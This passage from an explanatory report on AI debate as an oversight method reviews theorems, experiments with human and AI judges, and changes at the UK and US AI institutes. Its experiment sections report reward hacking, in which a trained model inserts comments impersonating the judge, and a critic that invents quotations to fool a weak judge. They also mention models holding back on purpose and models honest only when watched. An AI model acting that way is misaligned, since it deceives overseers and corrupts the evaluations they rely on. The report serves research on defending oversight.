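The same method can shorten the judge's own work. In a debate about the car game, she has to read the whole debate to check that both players followed the rules. Her checking is also a computation, so Alice can write out every step and Bob can name the step that is wrong. If checking a debate about a question of *n* bits takes a circuit of *n*³ gates, the judge reads 3 log₂ *n* + 3 bits. For a question of 1,024 bits, she reads 33 bits.

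Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove their main theorem, that the problems a judge can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits (at most a fixed multiple of log *n*) are exactly the class PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with the help of a polynomially long note that may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. Debates with a polynomial-time judge can settle only problems in PSPACE, so a judge who reads O(log *n*) bits can settle every problem that those debates can.

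A counting argument proves the converse. The judge can choose where to look next based only on the bits she has read so far, so if she reads *a* log₂ *n* bits, there are only about *n*ᵃ places she could ever look. The debaters can skip the rounds she would never look at, and the note can be a table of polynomial size that holds all her instructions.

The same counting shows that she can't read much less. To say whether a string of a million bits has an even number of 1s, she must be able to reach each of the million positions, which requires reading at least 20 bits. Choosing at random where to look saves her no more than about three bits, even if she is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

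One side result matters to complexity theorists with no interest in AI. Proving that the judge must read log₂ *n* + 6 bits for some problem in NP would show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8*n* gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the best proven lower bound for any explicit problem of this kind at about 5*n* gates.

The theorem is a much weaker guarantee for oversight because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. This hardly matters in the million-gate example, where Alice runs the circuit and Bob reruns it to compare. But for a hard problem in PSPACE, both would have to find the best move in games with more possible lines of play than any computer could search. The obfuscated arguments problem arises because real debaters can't do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters' computing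 power were limited.

The model also counts only bits, so the output of an AND gate counts the same as the answer to whether an experiment was well designed, which might take an expert an afternoon to work out. How to include such questions in the count is another of their open problems.

### Checking one paper in ninety-nine

Li and colleagues returned to debaters with limited power in October 2026. In their protocol, Bob only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion. He doesn't have to find the flaw, or even estimate how likely each sub-claim is.

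In their example, an AI named Alice has written a quantitative social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. There are 99 published papers, and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions.

If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers qualify, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even without knowing which, Bob has at least a 17 in 66 chance of catching her, or about one in four, if he picks one of the 66 at random and has it checked. If she says only 50 of the 99 qualify, a single error would overturn the majority, and his chance may be as low as one in 50.

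Fractional block sensitivity generalises these two numbers to any way of combining sub-claims. Some sets of Alice's answers would reverse the conclusion if every answer in the set were wrong. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in each of these sets add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that allows this.

With 66 papers in favour, any 17 of them form such a set, so each paper can have a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or just under 4. With a bare majority of 50, each paper is such a set on its own and needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. If all twenty modules have to be correct, the sensitivity is 20. Sensitivity is the same number *ρ* that measures stability in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate. Scientists use a related idea when they combine many studies and drop each one in turn to see whether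 the conclusion changes.

The protocol requires everyone to agree in advance on a limit for *ρ*. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-questions and answers those too, and her sub-answers have to add up to her main answer. Bob then works out the weights. If their total is over the limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-question at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and they repeat the procedure on it. After *d* rounds, the judge answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if her answer to it matches.

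If her main answer was wrong, the weights of her wrong sub-answers must add up to at least 1. All the weights total at most *ρ*, so Bob has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a wrong sub-answer. The same is true in every later round, so he catches her at the end with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ.

Suppose that every question splits into 99 sub-questions, that *ρ* is 4 and that there are three rounds. The full argument has 99³, or 970,299, final questions. In a single debate, the judge answers one of them and has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. After 293 debates, the chance of having caught it is at least 99%, so the judge answers 293 questions instead of nearly a million. If Alice were allowed bare majorities, with a *ρ* of 50, the same confidence would take about 576,000 debates. Each further round also multiplies the number of debates needed, by about four when *ρ* is 4.

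An obfuscated argument of the kind Barnes described fails in the first round. The false claim that none of a million ranges contains a factor fails if even one range does, so its sensitivity is a million. Bob can point this out without knowing anything about factoring. A long, sound proof fails in the same way. Li and colleagues think the rule is natural when the individual judgements are fuzzy, and that people should be suspicious of an argument that collapses if one such judgement is wrong.

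### Honesty as the best reply to anything

This protocol removes both limits of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for every question, so repeated debates about one pull request show whether Alice was right about it. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither could do better by playing differently, whatever the opponent does. Bob doesn't need to study Alice, because the weights depend only on how she has structured her argument. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable and tractable as a result. Experiments are needed to show whether real training reaches either kind of equilibrium.

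The rules also make no allowance for judge error. An honest Alice never loses in the theorem, because the judge's answers are treated as correct by definition, so a single loss in 293 debates is enough to show that she isn't honest. But if the judge errs at random on 1% of questions, an honest Alice will lose about three of the 293 debates. The developers would then have to distinguish an Alice who loses 1% of the time from one who loses about 2.5% of the time, and they would need many more debates to do so reliably.

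Bob's part has also become almost mechanical. In the example of the papers, a short program could do the sums and pick one at random. Li and colleagues note that debaters in the original 2018 theorem had to know which sub-claim was false, and they ask whether a better protocol could make use of Bob being as capable as Alice.

They also proved a limit on how much a better protocol could gain without new assumptions. Suppose a checker sees Alice's whole argument and can put a limited number of questions to the judge. Some set of final questions would overturn the conclusion if their answers changed, yet receives on average at most 1/*ρ*ᵈ of the checker's questions. If the falsehood is hidden there, the checker will probably miss it. To be right 99% of the time whether or not Alice is lying, the checker has to ask at least 0.98 × *ρ*ᵈ questions. In the example with a *ρ* of 4 and three rounds,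 this comes to 63, while the protocol uses 293. The limit holds under any rules of debate, as long as the argument is this sensitive at every step and the final questions are all different.

The proof applies when human judgement is a black box, like the oracles in all the earlier theory of debate. Going further would require looking inside the black box, as Shamir's proof does. Li and colleagues find this implausible for human judgement, because it would in effect mean reading the code that runs it.

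*How to Avoid Debate*, by MIT researchers, reaches nearly the same boundary from another direction. Its single-prover method needs a conclusion that survives a few wrong answers, and Li and colleagues show that this condition is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer has the same weight. The MIT method also needs the whole computation fixed in advance, while Alice can make up her argument as she goes. But if an argument is stable enough for debate to work, it isn't obvious that the second debater adds much.

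The MIT team's other method assumes that the source of answers follows a simple algebraic formula, a low-degree polynomial. The judge then needs to look up only one answer. Any fixed database can be converted into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can be.

### Debaters who don't know the judge

In these protocols the debaters can work out what the judge will accept, but in practice they have to learn it from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues studied that problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026). They doubt that AI systems' advantage over people will come mainly from computing power. No physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, so a system that seems to do so, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

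In Lechner and colleagues' model, Alice and Bob debate a series of yes-or-no questions. Alice proposes an answer to each one, both of them argue, and the judge says which answer the arguments support. The debaters know the set of possible judges but not which one they have, and they never see the true answers. The researchers count how many times Alice is wrong.

They found problems on which debaters who try to beat each other never learn, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. This could happen because Alice can't tell from a lost debate whether her answer was wrong or she defended a right answer badly, and an opponent has no reason to help her find out. A partner could choose arguments that make the judge's verdict informative. This doesn't yet give developers a better training method, because the cooperating debaters share the goal of making few mistakes,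 and nobody can reward them for that when nobody knows the true answers. Two copies of a model that cooperate for some other reason are the risk raised in the safety case sketch.

Errors by the judge also do more damage in debate than in ordinary learning. A learner that sees the right answers, with some misprinted, can keep its mistakes to little more than the number of misprints. For debate, Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that the best learner can master with *m* mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge errs *k* times, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *m* × *k*. With an *m* of 10 and 100 judge errors, that is on the order of a thousand mistakes. These problems are deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how much harm a few bad verdicts would do in a typical debate.

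### Who wrote the theorems

Google DeepMind employees were among the authors of all three of the main papers, and UK AISI staff were among the authors of two.

| Result | Date | Google DeepMind | UK AISI | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | June 2025 | Jonah Brown-Cohen, Georgios Piliouras | Geoffrey Irving | Three authors, who joined for the 2026 correction |
| Debate query complexity | February 2026 | Jonah Brown-Cohen, Georgios Piliouras | Geoffrey Irving, Simon Marshall | Ilan Newman (Haifa), Mario Szegedy (Rutgers) |
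| Sensitivity-based debate | October 2026 | Jonah Brown-Cohen | None | Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun (Texas at Austin), Lijie Chen (Berkeley) |

Brown-Cohen is the only person who worked on all of them. The acknowledgments in the prover-estimator debate paper also credit Buhl, Benjamin Hilton, Pfau and Marshall for discussions and comments, so the institute contributed more to it than the author list suggests. UK AISI has since named the protocol among those it wants outside complexity theorists to improve.

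By October 2026 the work no longer depended on the AI safety institute's own staff. A grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to Scott Aaronson supported Li, and an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation supported Xun. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper lists Irving at Resolution, the nonprofit he had moved to, with a note that he did the work while at the AI safety institute.

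## 2024 to 2026: Experiments with human and AI judges

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters play nearly as well as they can, that their arguments are stable, and that the judge answers the last small question reliably. Only experiments can show whether real debates meet these conditions. Since 2023, researchers have learned a good deal about judges, something about how training changes debaters, and very little about the stability of arguments.

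### Stories the judge can't read

The early experiments withheld information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, the usual baseline, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

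These gains came partly from hiding the story from the judge, because the debaters could quote passages the judge had never seen. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) gave weak AI judges problems in maths, code and logic that they could read in full. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but by less, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Consultancy can also be too easy a baseline to beat. Michael said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in one early comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time. He and Samuel Arnesen then trained a better-calibrated judge and a model that debated copies of itself. Debate was the only method they tried in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters improved.

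Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. They estimated that, with a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and less than 15% of the time in each of the others. Success rates fell in all four games as the gap widened.

Irving thinks experiments like these are weak evidence of what skilled liars would do. In Khan's debates, a program checked the debaters' quotations against the story and told the judge which ones were real. In *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in early 2026, Irving pointed out that honest debaters still won more often when the researchers turned the checker off. A liar could then have invented any quotation, and the judge could not have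 told it from a real one, so the rules can't explain why honesty was winning. Irving suggested that the models were bad at inventing plausible lies, gave themselves away, or were somewhat inclined to tell the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports the last explanation.

Irving recalled that the dishonest debaters in Barnes's experiments at OpenAI sometimes won by steering the debate into an area where everything was confusing. No theorist had predicted the tactic. He regretted that little work of this kind was done over the next several years, and said he had failed to get it started at DeepMind. UK AISI now wants outsiders to do this work. *Cognitive Science*, its list of problems for that field, proposes small human trials, including one to test whether cross-examination helps human judges as much as OpenAI's team thought.

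### What a critic adds

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate helps in some experiments but not others. A strong model solves a problem, and a weaker judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is right. In their version of consultancy, the solver defends its own work, while in their version of debate, a second copy of the solver says whether it agrees, and the two then argue.

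The study used 976 problems from programming contests and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule for transforming a grid from a few examples. A computer could check every solution, so the researchers knew when a judge was wrong. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70 solutions out of 100 are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

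| Task | Debater | Judge | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

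Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones hardly more often. Approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces the faulty reasoning behind it.

Debate worked only in the pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It failed in the other two, even though the debater was the stronger model in all five pairs.

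The judge also had to check what the critic said. If the critic claimed that a program fails on an empty list, for example, a careful judge would work through the program with that input. The judges in the two failing pairs tended to report that the critic disagreed without checking the claim. Having a critic made the gpt-oss judge do less of its own checking. It checked for itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% of those from debate.

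Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest using less compute by having one critic check each answer once.

Five pairs is a small sample, and the figures depend on how the judge is prompted. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The critics were also free to say what they believed and had not been trained to win. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use honest advice from a better-informed critic, but it doesn't test the claim behind debate, that a critic trying to mislead the judge will lose.

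### Training against a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the judge harder. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model on debates and measured whether its answers improved. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge scores a model's answers during training. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to get high scores from the judge instead of getting the answers right. The team included Brown-Cohen, who co-wrote the theorems on doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate.

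The model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the tasks were competition maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The same model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who wrote a critique. The judge then decided eight separate times whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts were in her favor, she got 0.75 points and Bob got 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

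Without Bob, Alice's scores went up while her accuracy went down. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Over the same run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, Alice didn't develop these habits, and the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

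The gain of two percentage points is modest. It matters more that accuracy did not decline afterward. A company that trains a model to write research reports has no list of correct answers, so it can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training at that point.

Kenton and colleagues got this result only after restricting Bob. In their first attempts, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. They penalised critiques over a set length, and limits of up to 150 words solved the problem. They concluded that judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

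The 150-word limit may prevent an honest critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake, and the most important mistakes in a long research report are likely to be subtle.

Even with the limit, Bob didn't become honest. The researchers told him to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, because he scored points only when Alice lost. Many of his objections pointed to steps she had skipped. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex.

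Bob behaved worse in front of a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fifty words, Bob made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy close to what it had been with the normal judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found that replies did not help, but their critics had not been trained to win. Replies probably help more once a critic has learned to bluff.

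In another test the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon taught her to ignore the instruction, since solving the problem was the easier way to win. But when they told Bob to mislead the weaker judge, training did not stop him from inventing errors. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model that learned bad aims in training may not drop them as easily as it drops an instruction.

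Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier maths problems at about the same time, with less encouraging results. The debaters' solutions also improved, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the results differed partly because Wells's model could already solve most of its problems and had little left to learn.

This work was all in mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one when a question has no right or wrong answer. Most of the questions that debate is meant for are of that kind.

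### How close to best play

The institute's safety case sketch called for evidence that a company's debaters had come close to equilibrium, and Kenton and colleagues began to measure this. They matched Alice from one stage of training against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later. Bob seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and Alice about 40% of the way through. They found no sign that the two were cycling through strategies, with each new one beating the last.

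A further test suggests that the debates stopped improving before Bob reached the limit of his ability. The researchers trained him separately on a fixed set of Alice's solutions, this time using the correct answers. When they rewarded him for saying whether each solution was right, he learned to do it accurately. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too erratic or stubborn for him to learn from. The safety case sketch describes a similar risk of a false plateau, but one caused by models holding back on purpose.

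It's also unclear how much a skilled opponent matters. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 with advice from Simon Marshall and Jacob Pfau. Its researchers had a model write fifty solutions to each problem, fifty critiques of each solution and twenty replies to each critique, and used a weaker model to judge the results. They then imitated the effects of training by selecting from these outputs, without training any models. Picking the solution that scored best out of ten imitated a model that training had pushed towards pleasing the judge, and picking the most damaging critique imitated a critic trained the same way. The main experiment covered only 28 problems because each cost about $500.

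On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this effect. But the best critique out of ten was no more useful than an ordinary one, within the margin of error, so debate in this experiment worked about as well without selecting for strong critiques.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in their preliminary runs. Training Alice against a fixed critic worked no better than training her without one, and they concluded that Alice and the critic must learn together. Both results could be right, because choosing the best of ten solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than thousands of rounds of training, which give Alice time to find whatever a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment's researchers also say that a better critic may start to matter only once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one.

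Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even perfect play might not be enough for safety, because an honest debater who wins can still choose which true things to say to serve some other aim.

### Human judges and AI judges

Real judges have their own opinions, unlike the judges in the theorems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technical developments that few people know much about.

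For one question, participants had to say whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Anyone who believes supersonic airliners never flew will tend to choose the second answer, which is wrong. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief of this kind. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued the question in three short turns each.

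Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Consultancy made no significant difference (51% before, 49% after). The gain from debate is substantial, but with only two possible answers, 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Groups did better. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. UK AISI had asked about both methods in its list for cognitive scientists, and Carro and colleagues give a first answer on each, though only for short debates on a narrow range of questions.

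AI judges were less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both knew far more than the human participants at the start, so they had less to gain. When the researchers told the models to hold one of the mistaken beliefs, accuracy stayed low even after the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%.

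Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up during discussion 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, though with only three judges the difference could have been due to chance.

These results complicate the safety case because nobody could afford to have people judge millions of training debates. The institute's sketch has a model imitate human judges, and DeepMind's experiment used an ordinary AI model as the judge. If AI judges don't correct their mistakes as people do, good results with human judges don't carry over to training. A model trained specifically to imitate people might behave more like them, but Carro and colleagues didn't test one.

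### Stable arguments

Stability has had the least testing, although the newest protocols depend on it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true. The two Harvard students used questions about long stories, with stronger models in place of a human judge.

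The training didn't work. Bob's estimates did not improve, and in a sample debate they stayed close to 50% even though he could see the whole story. Alice's behaviour hardly changed. Her sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, so it rarely mattered whether they supported it stably.

Guan and Hou see a structural problem in this, because rules that reward honesty in theory may not give a model anything to learn from in practice. But their experiment can't separate that problem from the trouble small models have following long stories. Their main model had only a billion parameters, and their largest had eight billion and took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. They also trained Bob to match the stronger models' verdicts, whereas in the theory he earns whatever Alice loses. And they didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol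 was designed to solve.

The final step of most protocols requires a person to judge one small piece of an argument, and some older evidence tests whether people can do this. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each person saw a single step. Participants caught some of the invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. An argument would have to be very stable for judges this inconsistent to evaluate it reliably.

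No one has shown what trained AI debaters would do with an obfuscated argument, which usually takes many rounds to build. Irving said that the models in experiments up to about the start of 2025 couldn't manage more than two rounds, far short of the dozens envisioned in the original proposal. He added that the AI companies had done hardly any work on the problem.

In its list for cognitive scientists, UK AISI still describes prover-estimator debate as untested and asks for a trial with human participants. It also asks for experiments that measure how much an oversight method's result changes when its inputs change slightly. For the review of 99 published papers, that could mean giving the same papers to several groups of readers and counting how often the majority view differs between groups. The institute said it knew of no earlier work on this question.

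## 2025 to 2026: Changes at both institutes and the UK theorists' departure

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025. The British institute then started a fund that gave alignment researchers £27 million, while the American one received a list of duties that did not obviously include theory. By November 2026 Irving and Christiano were both leading nonprofits, and each had planned to keep only an advisory role in government.

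### New names

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical weapons or attack computer networks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its scope, since the founding paper of 2023 had listed filter bubbles as a possible subject of study. Work on loss of control continued, and three months later the Alignment Team published its agenda and its safety case sketch based on debate.

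That autumn, Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became the institute's interim director. He replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, who moved up to run AI policy at the science department. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described Beaumont's appointment as a sign that the focus on national security would last. Jade Leung had become the prime minister's AI adviser in August while remaining the institute's chief technology officer. A reshuffle also brought in a new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and a new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Irving stayed as chief scientist.

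In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to keep the word "safety" in the US institute's new name, and an early draft of the press release that left its responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

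CAISI stayed within NIST, the standards agency. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the center's evaluations would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Much of this was familiar, since the department had hired Christiano in 2024 to test models for capabilities that bear on national security. But the center would also assess foreign rivals' AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and help American standards dominate internationally. It would also protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

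This list doesn't rule out theory, and it includes collaborative research with companies. But debate is for supervising systems that know more than their judges, and nobody can yet demonstrate the worst risks from such systems. A CAISI official who wanted to fund a theorem about debate would have struggled to say which duty it served. The center's published work fits the list much better. It includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and a post about AI agents that cheat on their tests.

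In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the center changed its name again. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the third name along with the duties from 2025.

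### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a scalable-oversight researcher who had worked at Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lost the post within days. Before joining Anthropic, Burns was the lead author of OpenAI's 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization, which trained strong models on the judgements of weaker ones and measured how far the strong models outperformed the weak ones. The weak models stood in for people who will one day have to train systems more capable than themselves.

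According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk repeated a Washington Post report that the White House had only just realised he used to work there, and that officials asked him to resign. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

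The department gave a milder account. An official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and thanked Burns for being willing to serve. By this account, the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing new-staff paperwork. Mitchell first wrote that Burns would be leaving CAISI but later removed the line, so it is unclear whether Burns had started the job.

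The department didn't say why it had changed its mind, so its account doesn't contradict the press reports about Anthropic. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is a likelier reason for such a sudden reversal than new doubts about Burns's qualifications. Two years earlier, NIST staff had reportedly objected to Christiano because they worried about his views on AI risk. If the press is right, the objections to Burns came from the White House and concerned his former employer.

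His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the appointment had always been temporary, but when the department introduced him as the next director in April, it praised his scientific leadership and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman became acting director while remaining director of NIST, a post he had held only since 30 June. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). The department said it expected to name a permanent head within weeks.

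By then Lutnick had invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage the center jointly with his department. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information in October, he did so about six months earlier, around the time Burns came and went. The administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

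The report relies on unnamed officials, and Reuters could not immediately get a comment from either side. But the White House has an obvious reason to want the center close. CAISI has a part in the administration's framework for testing the most advanced models before companies release them, and release decisions can't wait for a research programme.

### Christiano returns to his nonprofit

Christiano stayed at the center through the change of government. NIST last updated its profile of him, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), in April 2024, when he was head of AI safety. He writes on his website that he was later technical lead at both the AI Safety Institute and CAISI, and that he is now a technical adviser. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, gives his title as Senior Tech Advisor. He has said that the post takes one day a week and that he holds it as a special government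 employee, a category that lets outside experts work for the government part-time.

In 2026 he returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as its executive director. He expects most current safety methods to keep working for some time, but he puts the chance that they break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30%. If they do, he thinks people will have months or perhaps a few years to find an alternative in the middle of a crisis, so somebody should start working on one now.

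ARC's alternative starts from a difference between neural networks and most other things a computer can simulate. If a simulation of billiard balls shows them gathering on one side of the table, a physicist can, with enough work, find out why and then predict what will happen on a table of another shape. But nobody can work out from a large language model's internal calculations how often it will solve a certain kind of maths problem. Researchers have to run the model and count.

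A model might tell the truth in training because it is honest or because it believes someone is checking, and its answers look the same in both cases. If researchers could explain the behaviour from the model's internals, they could tell which reason applied and predict what the model would do when it thought nobody was looking. ARC hopes to use such predictions in training, so that a model gains nothing by being honest only when observed.

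The plan assumes that every such behaviour has an explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the model, which he gives less than an even chance. He puts ARC's odds of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The heuristic estimators that he and Jacob Hilton wrote about in 2024, which guess a quantity from arguments that fall short of proof, are an early part of the same programme. The plan as he describes it doesn't include debate or amplification.

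In September 2026 Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the foundation and the company, but the foundation describes his role at the company as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he explained that he believed the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices.

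To avoid a conflict of interest, he has withdrawn from all of CAISI's work on OpenAI and from all its model evaluations. The Commerce Department gave him the job of running evaluations in 2024. He must therefore spend his one day a week there advising on other matters.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's institute meanwhile began funding outside alignment research. In July 2025, two months after the Alignment Team published its list of open problems, the institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. Researchers from any discipline could apply for between £50,000 and £1 million, plus computing time and advice from the team's scientists. Irving said at the launch that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development".

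The £15 million (about $20 million) was a large sum for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, then the biggest charitable funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024. Another British agency, ARIA, was already spending £59 million on a single programme, Safeguarded AI.

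The project's advisers included several people interested in the theory of debate. Shafi Goldwasser co-invented interactive proofs. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote the 2018 amplification paper with Christiano and Amodei. Andrea Lincoln is a computer scientist at Boston University, and Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI committee that Christiano later joined.

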